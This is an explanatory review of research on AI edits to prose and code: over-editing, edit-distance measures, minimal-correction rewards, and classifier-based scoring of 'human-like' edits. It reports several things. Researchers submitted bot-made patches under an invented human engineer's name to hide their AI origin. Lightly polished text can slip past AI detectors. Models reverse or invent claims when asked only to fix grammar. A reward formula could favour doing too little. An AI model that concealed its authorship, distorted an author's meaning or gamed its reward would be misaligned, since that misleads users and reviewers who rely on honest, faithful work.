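# Human-likeness as a target for AI-generated edits, and whether reviewers or classifiers should judge it

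## What an AI edit is and three things "human-like" can mean

An AI edit is a change that an artificial intelligence system makes to an existing text or program. Most such systems are large language models, which learn from vast collections of writing and code how to continue or transform what a user gives them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these models to correct letters and tighten essays, and coding assistants use them to fix bugs in software.

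Models often change more than a person would. Some researchers therefore train them to make edits that resemble a human editor's, hoping people will find these edits easier to check, accept or refuse. The resemblance could also make the AI's involvement harder to notice. "Human-like" can refer to at least three different properties of an edit, and a test for one can miss the others.

### Editing and writing from scratch

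Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, write an edit as a pair, e = (s, t), where s is the span of text to rewrite and t is its replacement, which is empty in a deletion. A document revision may contain dozens of edits, and the way an editor divides them up affects how easily the author can choose among them. For example, turning "the taxes are" into "the tax is" changes two words that depend on each other. If the editor suggests the two changes separately, an author who accepts only the first gets "the tax are". Ziegenbein and colleagues observe that people tend to put dependent changes into one self-contained edit, while models tend to spread them across several.

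A model that edits has to satisfy a request, as it would when writing from scratch, but it also starts from a source with a meaning, a voice and parts that already work. A reader can therefore ask how much of the source survived and whether the changed parts needed changing. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) argue in *When Models Edit Too Much* that small code patches are easier to review and preserve design choices that the original programmer left implicit. They use the term over-editing for a correct repair that changes more than the task requires.

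Editing also blurs authorship. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting AI editing, contrasts two ways of mixing human and machine work. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, every word has a single author. If a model paraphrases the person's paragraph, the ideas come from the person and much of the wording from the model, so the words can't be divided between them. It may then be impossible to say clearly who wrote the text, but we can still say how much an AI changed it.

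Requests of this kind are common. Thai and colleagues cite *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which found that about two thirds of the writing requests people send to ChatGPT ask it to modify the user's own text. The study was done by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and academic economists. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages so that no researcher read them. They defined modifying text broadly, to include editing, critiquing, translating, and generating arguments or summaries.

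David Deming, who co-wrote the study, reported in the newsletter forklightning that writing made up 28.1% of all messages, including 10.6% for editing or critiquing supplied text and 4.5% for translation. Editing and critiquing alone make up about 38% of writing requests, well short of two thirds. The sample excludes business accounts and coding tools that connect to models directly, so it is weak evidence of how often people ask for edits to code.

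### One sentence, two edits

Suppose an author has written "Only a fool would defend this tax" and asks a model to make the sentence less insulting. The model might return either of these:

- (a) "It is hard to defend this tax."
- (b) "Many economists consider the levy difficult to justify."

A standard way to compare them is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Researchers often divide it by the length of the longer text, so that 0 means no change and 1 means that nothing stayed in place:

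normalised distance = edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

Version (a) replaces "Only a fool would" with "It is hard to" and keeps "defend this tax". That takes four substitutions in a seven-word sentence, so the word-level distance is 4/7, or 0.57. Version (b) has eight words and shares none with the original. Turning the original into version (b) takes at least seven substitutions and one insertion, so the distance is 8/8, or 1.0.

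The measure shows how much the text changed, not how its meaning changed. "Only a fool would oppose this tax" is only 1/7, or 0.14, from the original, but it reverses the author's opinion. Version (b) has a different fault, since it adds the claim that many economists hold this view, for which the author may have no evidence.

Real models make changes of this sort, even under narrow instructions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave several models student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each essay. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for the cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model told to correct only the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the student's conclusion but reversed the reason for it and dropped the "perhaps".

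### Three meanings of "human-like"

An edit has *human-like form* if its size, locality and pattern are typical of the edits people make. Judging this requires the text before and after the change. Version (a) plausibly qualifies because it replaces one continuous span and leaves the rest alone. People sometimes replace whole sentences, as version (b) does, so the standard is what is typical for a task, not what a person could conceivably do.

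An edit has *indistinguishable origin* if a given judge, human or machine, cannot tell that an AI made it. The judge has to be specified because a trained reader or software may detect an AI edit that a hurried reader misses.

*Reviewer acceptance* means that a competent reviewer would approve the edit on its merits, whoever made it. For an essay, the reviewer may be its author or a copy editor. For software, it is usually a maintainer, someone responsible for the project who reads a proposed change (a pull request) before merging it into the code.

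A machine judge is normally a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories. An AI-editing detector is a classifier that estimates from a finished text whether, or how much, an AI edited it. Classifiers usually produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. For example, a detector might score three AI-edited texts at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two human-only texts at 0.5 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.3, it flags all three AI-edited texts and one of the two human-only texts, so its false positive rate, the share of human-only texts it wrongly flags, is 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.55 removes the false positive, but the detector then misses one AI-edited text.

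The AUC, a common summary of a detector's performance across all thresholds, is the chance that a random AI-edited text scores higher than a random human one. In the example, the AI-edited text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC alone does not show how many people would be wrongly accused at a particular threshold.

An edit can have any one of the three properties without the others. The change from "defend" to "oppose" has the form of a proofreader's correction, but the author would reject it, and anyone who sees the suggestion knows its origin if the word processor marks it as an AI's. Even without such a mark, an edit's small size does not reliably hide an AI's involvement. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) ran then-current detectors on human texts before and after language models lightly polished them.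 One detector, GLTR, flagged 6.83% of the untouched texts and 40.87% of those to which GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" changes. Most of the polished texts still passed, and some may have changed more than their label implies, since models don't strictly follow instructions to edit lightly. Thai and colleagues regard an added comma or a corrected typo as too small to detect.

Version (b) can be human-like only in the sense of indistinguishable origin. The finished sentence is ordinary English, and a newspaper reader who sees nothing else might well think a columnist wrote it. But the edit replaced every word, and an author with no evidence about economists should reject it.

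Human authorship doesn't guarantee approval either. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports an experiment in which four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed patches without being told who or what had written them. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the 47 human-written patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The shortfall is partly due to the artificial setting, in which reviewers had no automatic checks to run, and partly to differences of taste, since they judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable. Patches by AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025 fared worse. After adjustment for the human baseline, about half of those that had passed the automated tests would not have been merged.

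A writer can also accept an edit that is not human-like in any other sense. If the writer of the tax sentence has a survey of economists and would rather cite it than call anyone a fool, they may gladly approve version (b), even though it replaces every word and carries a visible AI label.

Researchers in automatic software repair have argued over a similar case. In 2013 Kim and colleagues presented PAR, a program that fixed Java bugs with ten templates based on common repairs, and asked 17 students and 67 developers to rate its patches without knowing their source. Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, objected that none of the raters had worked on the software in question, so they could judge only whether a patch looked like good human code, not whether it was correct. Monperrus defends "alien code", meaning repairs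 that work but that no person would have written, and argues that the standard depends on the use. A system that repairs running software by itself may apply a strange, temporary fix if it works, but a system that makes suggestions to programmers has to produce something they can understand, even if it is incomplete.

### Showing what changed and showing who changed it

Four years later, Monperrus helped run a project that brought all three properties together. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) describes a bot that watched open-source Java projects for failing tests and tried to repair them before the developers did. A team member checked the form of each patch and passed it on only if it looked like a human fix. The team then submitted it under the name of Luc Esape, an invented junior engineer with a profile picture, which concealed its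 origin. The Java project's developers decided whether to merge it. In the first half of 2018, the bot drafted 102 patches, the team proposed 12, and developers accepted five.

Monperrus and colleagues likened the arrangement to a Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if a judge cannot tell it from a person. They justified the disguise, which they later disclosed, by citing evidence that developers accept a contribution less readily from a bot than an identical one from a human. The experiment cannot show how much the disguise helped, because the team sent no matching set of patches under the bot's own name.

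The developers who dealt with Luc Esape could see exactly which lines each pull request removed and added, but they had false information about who or what had made the changes. Readers of a magazine article with the note "edited with AI" and no earlier draft know that an AI took part but cannot tell which sentences it changed. A document with tracked changes, each under the name of the tool that made it, is transparent about both what changed and who or what changed it.

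Human-like form mainly affects how easily a reader can see what changed, since a short, self-contained edit is quick to compare with the original. Indistinguishable origin concerns who made the change, and it removes stylistic clues a judge might have used. An edit can read exactly like a person's work and still come with disclosure, an explicit statement or label that someone used AI.

### The choice of test

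The choice of judge also affects what a model learns when developers train it to make human-like edits. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward can come from classifiers, as in the work of Ziegenbein and colleagues, or from human ratings, usually through a second model that learns to predict them. In either case, the model gets better at whatever the reward measures, which may not be what its designers intended.

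If human-likeness is a target for AI-generated edits, should a classifier judge it, a reviewer, or neither? A classifier can cheaply score millions of edits on their form or apparent origin. A reviewer is slower and less consistent, but can check whether the economists in version (b) exist. Resemblance to human work may also be the wrong thing to certify, and edits might need to meet some other standard, such as preserving the author's meaning or being honestly labeled.

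## How AI edits differ from human edits in size and shape

Models tend to change too much when they edit either code or prose. Researchers can measure the excess most exactly in code, because they can break a working program on purpose and so know the smallest repair in advance. Prose rarely has a single right correction, so researchers compare a model's revision with a person's revision of the same text.

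### Measuring over-editing in code

Zhu and colleagues took 400 Python problems with working solutions from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming tasks. They automatically inserted one or two bugs into each solution, for example by swapping "<" for "<=", and kept a case only if the altered code failed its tests. Undoing the bugs gives a known repair. The functions average about ten lines, half of the repairs change a single token (a word, number or symbol of code), and none affects more than two lines.

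The researchers asked then-current models to fix the code and scored each successful repair by its *excess edit distance*:

excess edit distance = distance from the buggy code to the model's repair − distance from the buggy code to the known repair

Both are normalised edit distances, counted in tokens and ignoring comments and formatting. Suppose a function should return the first n items of a list, but the programmer wrote `return items[1:n]`, which skips the first item because Python counts from 0. Replacing the 1 with a 0 fixes the line and changes one of its seven tokens, so the distance is 1/7, or 0.14. A model might instead write `return list(items)[0:n]`, which makes the same correction but also copies the whole list first. This version has ten tokens and differs from the buggy line by one substitution and three insertions, so its distance is 4/10, or 0.40. The excess is 0.40 − 0.14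 = 0.26. An ordinary test would pass both repairs because they return the right items.

AI repairs can be much larger than the bug requires. One function needed a change to a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The new code checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve, and it passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. The researchers gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that fixed it every time, the median number of added lines per model ranged from 2 to 60.

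When models were simply asked to fix the function, their average excess across the benchmark ranged from 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.44 for GPT-5, both in reasoning mode. Claude Opus 4.6 also fixed more of the programs (91% against 71%), so models can succeed without over-editing. A good pass rate doesn't rule out heavy rewriting, though, since GPT-5.5 fixed 82% with an excess of 0.30. Longer reasoning helped some models and hurt others, and larger models did not consistently make smaller repairs.

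Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 successful but heavily rewritten repairs by five models to see what the extra code did. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again in a different way instead of patching the existing code. About 35% changed what the function returned or did, although five models that labelled a sample agreed only moderately on this category. In one program that recorded processor use, GPT-5.5 changed the file format from one record per line to a single array. The tests still passed, but another program that read the file line by line might have failed, so a reviewer has to check every added line for such changes.

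Three developers with five to ten years' experience checked whether the measure matches what reviewers want. They compared 100 pairs of successful repairs to the same programs, without knowing which models had written them or how they had scored. When a majority preferred one repair, it chose the one with lower excess 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% of the time for faithfulness to the original. The panel was small, and its members were acquaintances of the researchers. Models wrote all the repairs, so the result links small edits to easier review but does not show that small or easily reviewed edits look more human.

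A large excess isn't always a fault. In a separate audit of 100 successful repairs with high excess, one annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes, and could not decide about four. So the measure penalised valid fixes in about 18% of the 96 clear cases.

### Asking for smaller repairs and training for them

Asking models to preserve the original code removes much of the excess. The plain request in the experiment ended "Fix and complete my function", and a second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Averaged over 50 model settings, the addition lowered excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131, cut added complexity (branches and nesting beyond those in the known repair) by 26.6%, and raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. Excess distance fell in all 50 settings and nearly halved for GPT-5.5.

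Models can evidently make smaller repairs than they do by default. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model reads a request to fix code as a request to make it robust, and that the added words correct this misreading. Stricter wording can reduce the excess further. When they told Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, to change no more than three lines, its excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024 and its pass rate barely changed.

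The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, a still smaller model, to make small repairs without a special instruction. They used reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each damaged program and this reward:

- for a repair that fails the tests, −0.2
- for a repair that passes, 0.1 − excess edit distance

A repair as small as the known one therefore earns 0.1. The list-copying repair above, with an excess of 0.26, would earn −0.16. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a broken one. Such a severe penalty makes sense only because every bug in the training set has a small fix.

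On 20 kinds of bug that did not appear in training, the model fixed 78.2% of programs with an average excess of 0.050. A version rewarded only for passing the tests fixed 73.5%, with an excess of 0.189. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce the known repairs, the model fixed 93.2% of programs with familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% of those with unfamiliar ones. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on a general coding benchmark from 32.6% to 17.7%, whereas reinforcement learning left that score almost unchanged.

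After training, the average excess of the model's successful repairs also fell on real Java bugs, from 0.114 to 0.060. The evidence there is more limited, because the model fixed only about 7% of the bugs both before and after training.

This reward is calculated from tests, the damaged code and a known repair. It uses no examples of human editing and no classifier like those used in adversarially trained bug fixing, so it doesn't measure resemblance to human work. If developers want small, local patches, they can reward them directly. To do the same for prose, they would need a substitute for the tests, because otherwise a model could earn a good score by leaving every mistake in place.

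### The same text revised by people and by models

The best evidence on scope comes from keystroke records. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied how people revised computer science abstracts, some written by the papers' authors and some by AI. They divided each session into bursts, or short runs of editing in one place. For 200 bursts, they asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve the same passage the person had worked on.

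| Scope of the edit | People | Models, general instruction | Models told to match the person's scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Phrase | 53% | 14% | 46% |
| Sentence or more | 37% | 86% | 53% |

People mostly changed phrases, while models mostly changed whole sentences or more. An explicit instruction about scope closed much, but not all, of the gap. The 37% for people is high because Da Silva and colleagues picked the 200 bursts to include many kinds of edit. Across all 3,941 bursts, 29% covered a sentence or more. A person may return to the same sentence in a later burst, so the finished texts may differ less than the individual edits do.

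The large scope of models' edits may also help explain why they look scattered, which Ziegenbein and colleagues observed. If a model rewrites a sentence but keeps a few of the original words, software that compares the versions will show several small changes between those words.

Comparisons of finished texts also show that models change more than people do. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised the essays using the same expert comments. The researchers measured how far each revision shifted the essay's word frequencies, on a scale where 0 means no change. The students' revisions clustered around 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku, which altered the essays' meaning least of the three models, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision.

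Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. The students' own revisions, which had no such limit, typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also pushed essays by different people in much the same direction, while the students' revisions varied widely in direction. When many writers use the same models, shared patterns like these can show up in the word frequencies of large collections of text.

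Expert corrections may be a better standard than students' own revisions, since students may leave weak passages alone out of laziness or lack of skill. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) used 450 essays by learners of English, each with an expert's minimal corrections. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to correct the grammar and counted how many words differed from the expert's version. The model's corrections differed by 26.3%, about twice as much as the uncorrected essays, which differed by 13.0%.

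In one essay, a learner wrote that people search "the way how to learn english". The expert changed this to "for the way to learn English", which is correct but still sounds a little foreign. The model wrote "for ways to learn English", which is more idiomatic but changes a phrase the expert had left alone. Later in the sentence, the expert corrected "searches" to "search", while the model replaced the verb with "look for".

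Such changes gradually remove the writer's own style. Uluslu and colleagues had GPT-4o guess each writer's native language, with names and other obvious clues masked. It was right for 88.9% of the original essays, 85.1% of those the expert had corrected and 64.9% of those GPT-4o-mini had corrected. A learner may be glad to lose these traces of a native language, but GPT-4o-mini had been asked to fix only grammatical errors, and the traces were only partly due to those errors.

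### Does the meaning change too?

The studies disagree about how often large changes in wording also change the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently altered the conclusions of student essays, even when asked only to correct the grammar. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports smaller changes in meaning. Three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrote 300 personal stories, and van Nuenen scored how similar each rewrite was in meaning to its original. The average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for unrelated pairs of texts.

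The two results are compatible because a similarity score for a whole story mainly reflects its subject, and one reversed claim may hardly lower it. The score suggests that the models kept to the subject and events, but it cannot show that they preserved every statement. The tasks also differed. A model that makes an argument more balanced may change its conclusion, but a story about a road trip has no thesis to reverse.

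In the stories, all three models consistently reduced first-person pronouns and contractions and used longer words and more varied vocabulary. Asking them to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone made this shift in style 32% smaller but did not change its direction. Van Nuenen found that the request did more to stop models from adding dramatic or literary phrases than from removing the plain features of the original. The study had no human editors for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the shift would also have occurred if people had been asked to improve the same stories.

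### What restraint costs in prose

Research on grammar correction recognises two different jobs. Minimal correction fixes clear errors and leaves everything else alone, which helps a learner see what went wrong. Fluency editing may also rephrase correct sentences so that they sound natural. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, a 2025 paper, explains that the usual tests of minimal correction treat a wrong change as worse than a missed error. They score a system on precision, the share of its changes that are right, and recall, the share of errors that it fixes, and combine the two so that precision counts for more:

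F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

Suppose a text has ten errors. One system makes 16 changes, of which eight are right, so its precision is 0.5, its recall 0.8 and its F0.5 score 0.54. A more cautious system makes six changes, of which five are right. Its precision is 0.83 and its recall 0.5, so it scores higher, at 0.74, although it leaves three more of the ten errors in the text. That ranking suits a teacher who doesn't want to confuse a learner, but it may not suit someone about to send a job application.

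*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) measured this trade-off in seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When simply asked to fix errors, the models caught many mistakes but also rewrote correct phrases. An instruction to make minimal edits raised the F0.5 score by 1.1 to 10.9 points in six models and barely changed Claude Opus 4.6's. It also lowered recall by 6 to 22 points. In the code experiment, by contrast, the instruction to preserve the original slightly improved the pass rate.

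Putting many sentences into one request had a similar effect. When Karpo and Chernodub raised the number from one to 120, Gemini 3.1 Pro left 50.5% of sentences unchanged, up from 33.8%. Precision improved, but an automatic fluency score fell because the model left more awkward phrasing in place.

Other methods choose more carefully which edits to make. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, collect several corrections of the same text and keep only the edits that appear in most of them. A needless synonym is less likely to meet that threshold than the repair of a clear mistake. Developers can also train a model to make minimal corrections. The output of the trained system that Uluslu and colleagues tested differed from the expert's version by only 9.7% of words, less than the uncorrected essays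 did. With carefully chosen instructions and examples but no task-specific training, Karpo and Chernodub got Gemini 3.1 Pro to score 78.32 on a standard test, against 78.70 for the best single trained model.

### When a small edit is the wrong goal

All of these measures assume that most of the original should stay. Zhu and colleagues limit their study to local bugs and leave out new features and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). If a programmer asks a model to split one long function into five, nearly every line may have to move, so a small patch would suggest that the model had not done the job.

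Weak prose can also need broad changes. Da Silva and colleagues scored abstracts on five automatic measures, such as how clearly the sentences show who does what. Models improved the weakest abstracts by an average of 4.6 fewer percentile points when they had to match the scope of a person's edit than when they could choose the scope themselves. The limit made no clear difference for initially strong abstracts. When models freely revised whole abstracts, those that had been above the median for coherence fell by about 14 percentile points. Part of that fall may be statistical, since any rewriting that ignores the original will tend to pull extreme scores towards the middle. No reader judged these revisions, so the scores are only a rough guide to quality.

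Making edits small is also a different goal from making them human-like. More than a quarter of the bursts in the keystroke records covered a sentence or more, so a model that always made the smallest possible change would be unlike a human editor too. To resemble one, it would have to make large changes about as often as people do, and in the same places.

Professional writers sometimes change the meaning on purpose when they edit. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 of them to improve 1,057 model-written paragraphs. The writers made 8,035 edits, between seven and eight per paragraph. Experts generally preferred the writers' versions to model-edited ones, and preferred both to the unedited paragraphs. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that an editor has to balance keeping the meaning against changing it, because clichés often need to be replaced with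 something specific.

One of their examples is a model-written paragraph about a restaurant, with humming conversation and clinking chopsticks. The edited version calls the meal "our father-daughter dinner" and adds that the two have been coming since the narrator's mother died. These details make a dull paragraph more specific. They are legitimate because the model invented the scene, but adding them to a real person's memoir would be fabrication.

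## Scoring each edit for human-likeness with classifiers

A developer who wants edits that resemble a person's, not just small ones, needs a way to score the resemblance. Ziegenbein and colleagues built one for arguments from online debates, which may be insulting, flippant or hard to follow. Their system suggests edits that make a post more appropriate, and three classifiers determine whether each edit is human-like by checking it against fixed requirements. The classifiers were not trained to tell human edits from AI ones, as a discriminator is, or to find traces of AI in a finished text, as an AI-editing detector is.

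Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, suggests the edits. It receives a post as numbered sentences and returns a list of edits for each sentence, with a reason for each edit: toxic emotions, missing commitment to the discussion, missing intelligibility, or something else, such as severe spelling errors.

### Three tests for one edit

An edit counts as human-like only if it passes tests of similarity, fluency and conformity. Each test compares the original sentence with the same sentence after that one edit.

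For the similarity test, an embedding model converts each version of the sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with related meanings get similar lists, and the edit passes if the similarity is above 0.6757.

The fluency test uses a classifier to check whether the edit leaves the sentence at least as grammatical and natural as before. The edit doesn't have to fix every mistake, but it must not add one. This test lets an author accept edits one by one, because an edit that depends on another, such as changing "the taxes are" to "the tax are", should fail.

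Edits that each pass when scored separately may not work well together. In "This awful tax is awful", changing either "awful" to "unfair" removes the repetition, but accepting both changes repeats "unfair" instead.

The conformity test uses only the pattern of changes, not the words themselves. It labels each token as kept, kept inside the edit, deleted, added or substituted. If each word is one token, changing "Only a fool would defend this tax" to "It is hard to defend this tax" gives four substitutions followed by three keeps. A tiny language model, trained on such sequences from human edits, predicts each label from the ones before it. Its *perplexity* measures how poorly it predicts the sequence, so patterns that are common in human editing get low values. An edit passes if its perplexity is below the 99th percentile for human edits, so about 99% of those human edits would pass.

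The conformity model's input contains no words, so the model cannot distinguish changing "defend" to "oppose" from replacing any other single word. Only the similarity test could catch the reversal, and it may not, since the two sentences share a subject and six of their seven words. Human raters noticed such reversals in an earlier system, which Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) presented in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*. That system rewrote whole posts and in rare cases reversed the author's position by changing a single word, such as "not" to "is".

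### From the tests to a reward

The reward for a set of edits has two parts:

- edit reward = number of edits that pass all three tests ÷ number of edits suggested
- argument reward = appropriateness of the post after applying only the passing edits, or 0 if none pass

A fourth classifier, trained on people's judgements of online arguments, supplies the appropriateness score, which runs from 0 to 1. A weight, α, combines the two parts:

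total reward = α × argument reward + (1 − α) × edit reward

Ziegenbein and colleagues set α to 0.5 in every experiment, which gives appropriateness and the edit reward equal weight. If the model suggests six edits and four pass, the edit reward is 4/6, or 0.667. If the post scores 0.6 for appropriateness after those four edits, the total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.633. The two failing edits are never applied to the post, so leaving them out would keep appropriateness at 0.6 but raise the edit reward to 1 and the total to 0.8. During training, the model produces eight sets of edits for each post, and the sets that score above the group's average become more likely, so the model learns to stop suggesting edits that fail.

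The formula could also encourage a model to change too little. A model that only capitalised one letter would get an edit reward of 1. If the post's appropriateness stayed at 0.2, the total would be 0.6, almost as much as for the four useful edits. The trained model did not do this. The published pass rates imply that it suggested about 1,825 edits to the 225 test posts, or about eight per post, slightly more than before training.

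Ziegenbein and colleagues did not tune the weight. They write that it mainly affects how quickly training settles, but they report no results with other values. In the 2024 system, which balanced appropriateness against similarity to the original post, results depended heavily on the weights. The trained model made 96% of the posts acceptable to the classifier when the researchers rewarded appropriateness alone, but only 37% when they gave similarity more weight than appropriateness. The newer reward is built differently, so its results may be less sensitive to the weight, but confirming that would require an experiment.

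### Whose edits set the standard

The human edits come from a collection called IteraTeR, which Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022) describe in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*. They compared successive versions of Wikipedia articles, Wikinews stories and abstracts of papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. Ziegenbein and colleagues used 172,692 of these edits.

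Du and colleagues intended the collection only for formal writing. Someone tidying an encyclopedia article may edit differently from someone removing insults from a forum post. The students' revisions of argumentative essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied would be a closer match, but there are far fewer of them.

In the 2024 study, Ziegenbein and colleagues hired five native English speakers to rewrite 225 inappropriate posts from the same corpus as the newer system's test posts. On a similarity scale where 1 means the wording is unchanged, the human versions averaged 0.180, while those by a model trained to value similarity and appropriateness equally averaged 0.299. The people therefore changed more than the model did, probably in part because they were rewriting whole posts rather than suggesting separate edits. Still, a model trained on their rewrites would not have learned to make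 small, local edits.

The similarity cut-off also depends on the IteraTeR edits. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe 0.6757 as the "99th percentile" of the similarity scores for human edits, but they almost certainly mean that about 99% of human edits score above it. The cut-off would then match the one for conformity and exclude only the most drastic 1% of human edits. Read literally, "99th percentile" would mean that only 1% of human edits pass. That is implausible because most human edits leave much of the sentence alone and should score well above the cut-off, and even the untrained Llama model passed with 82% of its edits.

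On that reading, the test is lenient, because the collection contains many edits that were not meant to preserve meaning. Du and colleagues had people label 4,018 of the edits by purpose, and 22% updated or added information. *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (Kim, Du and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, discarded nearly 40% of the data because so many revisions changed the content or added or deleted a lot of text. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe no such filtering. If they kept these revisions, an edit could pass the similarity test while changing a sentence almost as much as the most drastic revisions of a news story.

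The fluency test depends even less on human judgement. Its good examples are IteraTeR edits that improved fluency, and its bad examples are similar edits in reverse, which put the error back. This gave 7,804 examples, but a classifier trained on them alone performed poorly on the edits that Llama suggested during training. The researchers therefore added 9,519 examples labelled by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, which made up 55% of the new total of 17,323. Most of the others also rely on machine labels, since Du and colleagues' annotators labelled only 942 fluency edits by hand and a classifier labelled the rest of the collection.

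In tests, 88.0% of the edits that the final fluency classifier passed were acceptable, and it passed 79.6% of all acceptable edits. The researchers prioritised the first figure because rewarding broken edits would do more harm in training than rejecting some good ones. The classifier therefore rejects about a fifth of fluent edits, and would presumably reject many human edits too.

### How many edits pass

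Ziegenbein and colleagues compared their system with several others on the 225 test posts. The table shows the share of edits that passed each test and the number that passed all three.

| System | Similarity | Fluency | Conformity | All three | Number passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 rewriting method, equal weights | 0.570 | 0.492 | 0.913 | 0.233 | 142 |
| Llama before training | 0.823 | 0.659 | 0.931 | 0.543 | 960 |
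| Llama trained with all three tests | 0.915 | 0.757 | 0.939 | 0.669 | 1,221 |
| Llama trained without the conformity test | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.893 | 0.709 | 996 |
| GPT-5, with instructions only | 0.935 | 0.675 | 0.975 | 0.618 | 1,683 |

The rise from 0.233 to 0.669 overstates the effect of the new reward. The 2024 method started from Alpaca, an older and weaker model. It also rewrote whole posts, so the researchers had to recover its edits with comparison software, which can split one rewritten sentence into fragments. The fairer comparison is with Llama before training, which already scored 0.543.

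Even that gain was measured with the same classifiers that supplied the reward. It shows that training worked as designed, but other evidence is needed to show that the edits became more human-like.

The conformity test comes closest to measuring human-like form, but it barely distinguishes the systems. At least 89% of edits pass it in every row of the table, and GPT-5, which had no training on this task, does better than the model trained to pass it. One reason is that the cut-off allows nearly every pattern found in human editing, including replacing a whole sentence. The test evaluates each edit separately, so it can't detect the main difference in Da Silva and colleagues' keystroke records, which is that models make large changes too often.

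Dropping the conformity test from training raised the share of edits that passed all three tests to 0.709, the highest of any system. Ziegenbein and colleagues keep the test because it improves conformity. The model trained with it also produced more passing edits in total (1,221 against 996), though GPT-5 produced the most.

These shares are harder to interpret because the researchers don't report how many human edits pass all three tests. If 99% of human edits pass the similarity test, 99% pass the conformity test and 80% pass the fluency test, and the results are independent, then roughly 78% pass all three. A score of 0.669 would then be fairly close to the human level, and a perfect score would be further from it.

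### Asking people about the same edits

Three native English speakers rated 200 edits by three of the systems, from 1 to 5, on the qualities the classifiers were supposed to measure. These were the average ratings:

| System | Similarity | Fluency | Conformity | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 rewriting method, equal weights | 3.13 | 3.48 | 3.75 | 3.97 |
| Llama before training | 4.29 | 4.38 | 4.21 | 4.42 |
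| Llama trained with all three tests | 4.41 | 4.46 | 4.24 | 4.46 |

Classifier scores for human-likeness rose clearly after training, from 0.543 to 0.669, but the raters saw almost no improvement, with averages of 4.42 and 4.46. Only the gain in fluency over untrained Llama was statistically significant. The raters also agreed only weakly with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33. With ratings this noisy and already close to the top of the scale, a study of 200 edits could easily miss a modest improvement, so the result doesn't show that training had no effect.

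The raters also seem to have meant something different by "human-like". The researchers' definition requires an edit to have all three qualities, so human-likeness should be no more common than the rarest of them. But the raters gave the 2024 method 3.97 for human-likeness, higher than for any of the three. They may have counted edits that changed the meaning or read awkwardly as human-like, since people make such edits too.

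The appendices show which edits scored highest on all four scales. One changed "I AM an atheist" to "I am an atheist", and another changed "should not mix" to "should remain separate" in a sentence about marriage and the government. The trained model made one of the worst suggestions for fluency when it turned "the one cardinal" into "the person cardinal". The 2024 method replaced "This is no different" with a claim about medical screening for women who run for office, which was among the worst edits for similarity.

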